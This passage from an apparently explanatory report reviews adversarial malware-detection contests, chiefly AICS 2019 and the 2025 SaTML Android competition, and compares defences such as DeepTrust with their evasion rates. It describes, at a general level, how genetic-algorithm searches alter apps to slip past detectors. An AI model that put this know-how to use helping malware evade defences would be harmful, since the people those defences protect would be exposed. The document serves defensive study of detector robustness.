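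The task was to sort Windows malware into five types: viruses, worms, trojans, packed malware and adware. The data included no benign files, so the contest could not measure false alarms. The 106,428 features recorded which system functions each program called when it ran, singly and in sequences of two or three. The organisers replaced the function names with numbers. Teams received 12,536 labelled training files and 3,133 unlabelled test files, and did not know which test files the organisers had altered or how.

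The addition-only rule can also fail for these features. If a program calls function A and then B, its vector records the pair "A, B". Inserting a call to C between them creates the pairs "A, C" and "C, B", but may remove "A, B". Adding to the program can therefore turn a one into a zero, and a monotone detector would lose its guarantee.

Li and colleagues could not train against the real attack, so they tried to make their networks insensitive to small changes of any kind. Their entry worked as follows:

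1. Convert each feature to 0 or 1, so that an attacker gains nothing by raising a count that is already high.
2. Give each of ten networks a random half of the features.
3. Train each network on slightly altered vectors as well as the originals, starting the search for alterations from several random points.
4. In four of the networks, add a component that learns to reconstruct a file's original vector from an altered one.
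5. Average the ten networks' outputs.

The contest used the macro F1 score, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five types. Li and colleagues' entry scored 88.3% on unaltered malware and 63.0% on altered malware. The organisers combined the two with a harmonic mean, which gave the winning score of 73.6%.

After the organisers released the labels, the team measured how much each part of its defence had helped. An undefended network scored 35.0% on the altered malware. Training on altered vectors accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score to 58.9%, and a version with five networks and the 0/1 conversion reached 63.0%.

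The same general framework did better in the team's Android experiments, where the defender had some information about the attacks. It correctly classified 98.5% of altered malware when the attacker worked from a substitute network. When the attacker had full access, it averaged 89.1%, but only 73.6% under one attack. On the contest's altered files, it classified 76.0% correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that defenders need to know as much as possible about the attack. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the contest also had five classes instead of two and entirely different features.

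The team also checked whether altered Android malware still worked. It turned ten altered vectors back into apps and ran them in an emulator. Eight of the ten originals had run, but only five of the altered versions did, even though the team had chosen the changes to be safe. Ten apps are too few to estimate a failure rate, and this attack could remove features as well as add them.

### The 2025 Android competition

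The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition tested detectors under conditions closer to real use. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised it for the 2025 SaTML conference on secure machine learning. It was part of an EU project, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA). Teams entered only detectors, and the organisers supplied the attacks.

The competition had three tracks:

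- The feature-space track altered vectors of up to 1,461,078 yes/no features, with limits of 25, 50 and 100 changes. The result at 100 changes decided the winner.
- The real-file track altered the apps themselves. ELSA describes the limit as one on the amount of injected data, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who won the feature-space track, describe it as 100 changed features.
- The time-drift track altered nothing. It tested detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 on four sets of newer apps from 2020 to 2022.

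In the first two tracks, a detector could raise false alarms on at most 1% of benign apps. The rules also banned signatures, lists of known files, and running apps to examine them. Each team ran the organisers' attack code on its own detector and uploaded the results, which the organisers could check by rerunning the submitted code. The attack tests, like the drift tests, used apps from after the training period.

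Both attacks used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It starts with many random lists of changes, mostly features taken from benign apps. It keeps the lists that most reduce the detector's malware score, combines them, makes some random replacements, and repeats until the malware evades the detector or time runs out. For real files, the program first tried each change on a copy of the app and kept only those that produced a valid file. This check is weaker than running the app to see whether it still does harm.

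The table converts the published detection rates into evasion rates. All figures are percentages, and those for altered apps come from the real-file track.

| Detector | Unaltered | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Altered apps | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 21.7 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 80.1 | 22.3 (unofficial) | 0.98 |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 24.6 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 0.44 |
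| SVM-CB | 24.6 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 0.82 |
| C-PCT | 40.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 0.40 |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 22.7 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 0.36 |

DeepTrust, the entry from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, clearly won the feature-space track, but 80.1% of the malware still evaded it after 100 changes. It also faced limited competition. One rival, DREBIN, is a standard linear detector from 2014 with no defence against evasion, and Battista Biggio, one of the organisers, co-wrote the papers behind the other three.

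The strict limit on false alarms partly explains why these detectors so often missed even unaltered malware. If 1% of apps were malicious, about 45% of DeepTrust's alarms on unaltered apps would be correct, compared with 7.5% for the GRAMS defence.

Results on feature vectors did not predict results on real files. C-PCT, a network trained on successive batches of data to avoid forgetting what it had learned, had no special defence against evasion. It was among the weakest entries in the feature-space track but had the best official score in the real-file track. In the time-drift track, which tested recognition of newer malware, no entry beat the undefended DREBIN baseline. The baseline's average F1 score was about 0.79, and DeepTrust came second with about 0.78.

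### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained to respond differently to the same app. They trained the strong network against up to 100 changes per app, and the weak one against up to 75, with fewer repetitions. The training changed the features with the largest gradients, much as GRAMS did, but unlike GRAMS it kept changes without checking whether they had increased the loss. Their paper does not cite the 2019 challenge.

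The strong network also learned from softened labels. If $y$ is the true label and $r$ is the malware probability from a separate set of decision trees, the network's target was

$$0.5\,y+0.5\,r.$$

For example, if the trees gave a malicious app a 0.6 probability of being malicious, the target was 0.8 instead of 1. This discourages the network from being overconfident about unusual apps.

To classify an app, DeepTrust goes through these steps:

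1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, it reports malware.
2. Otherwise, if the weak network's score is at least 0.5, it reports malware.
3. Otherwise, it consults a model trained on benign apps. If that model's output is at least 0.5, DeepTrust reports the app as benign.
4. Otherwise, it returns to the strong network and reports malware if that score is at least 0.5.

The paper calls the model in step 3 an anomaly detector. That step passes apps with a high output as benign, which makes sense only if a high output means that the app looks normal.

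An attacker therefore has to get past both networks, as with the "any part" rule that Quiring and colleagues used in 2020. The order of the steps can also mislead a search that uses only the final score. Suppose the strong network gives an app 0.80 and the weak one gives it 0.90. DeepTrust reports 0.80. If a change lowers the strong network's score to 0.75, the app passes the first step and DeepTrust reports the weak network's 0.90. The change helps the attacker but raises the reported score, so the genetic algorithm is likely to discard it.

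Some of DeepTrust's robustness may therefore come from confusing this particular search. At 100 changes, the strong network alone let through 87.6% of the malware, compared with 80.1% for the full system, although it did slightly better at 25 changes. Its false-positive rate of 1.7% was too high for the contest. Confusion might also help explain why altering real files got only eight more of the 1,250 malicious apps past DeepTrust. An attacker who knew the design could target both networks directly, as sigma-binary did with PAD-SMA, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report no such test.

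### What each contest could measure

The competitions differ most in what the attacker could learn about a detector and how much the attacker could change:

| Contest | Attacker's access | Change budget | False-positive limit | Working files | What a good defence score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017, images | None | 4 to 16 steps per colour value | Not applicable | Not applicable | It resists many prepared attacks on average |
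| Vision Challenge 2018, images | 1,000 queries per image | None, but smaller changes score better | Not applicable | Not applicable | The best attacks need large changes |
| AICS 2019, malware types | None | Not disclosed | None, no benign files | Not disclosed | It copes with one hidden set of alterations |
| Import challenge 2019 | None | None, additions only | None | No | It resists four prepared attack files |
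| SaTML 2025, vectors | Unlimited queries | 25, 50 or 100 features | 1% | No | It resists one adaptive search with few false alarms |
| SaTML 2025, real files | Queries | 100 features or a data limit | 1% | Valid files, behaviour unchecked | The same, for edited apps |

The 2025 competition fixed two of the import challenge's main weaknesses by adapting its attack to each detector and limiting false alarms. But it used the same search program against every detector, and no outside team tried to find a better one. In 2019, an outside attack exposed AME-AT's weakness.

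Microsoft's 2020 contest shows that one event can combine outside attackers, queries, a limit on false alarms and working malware.
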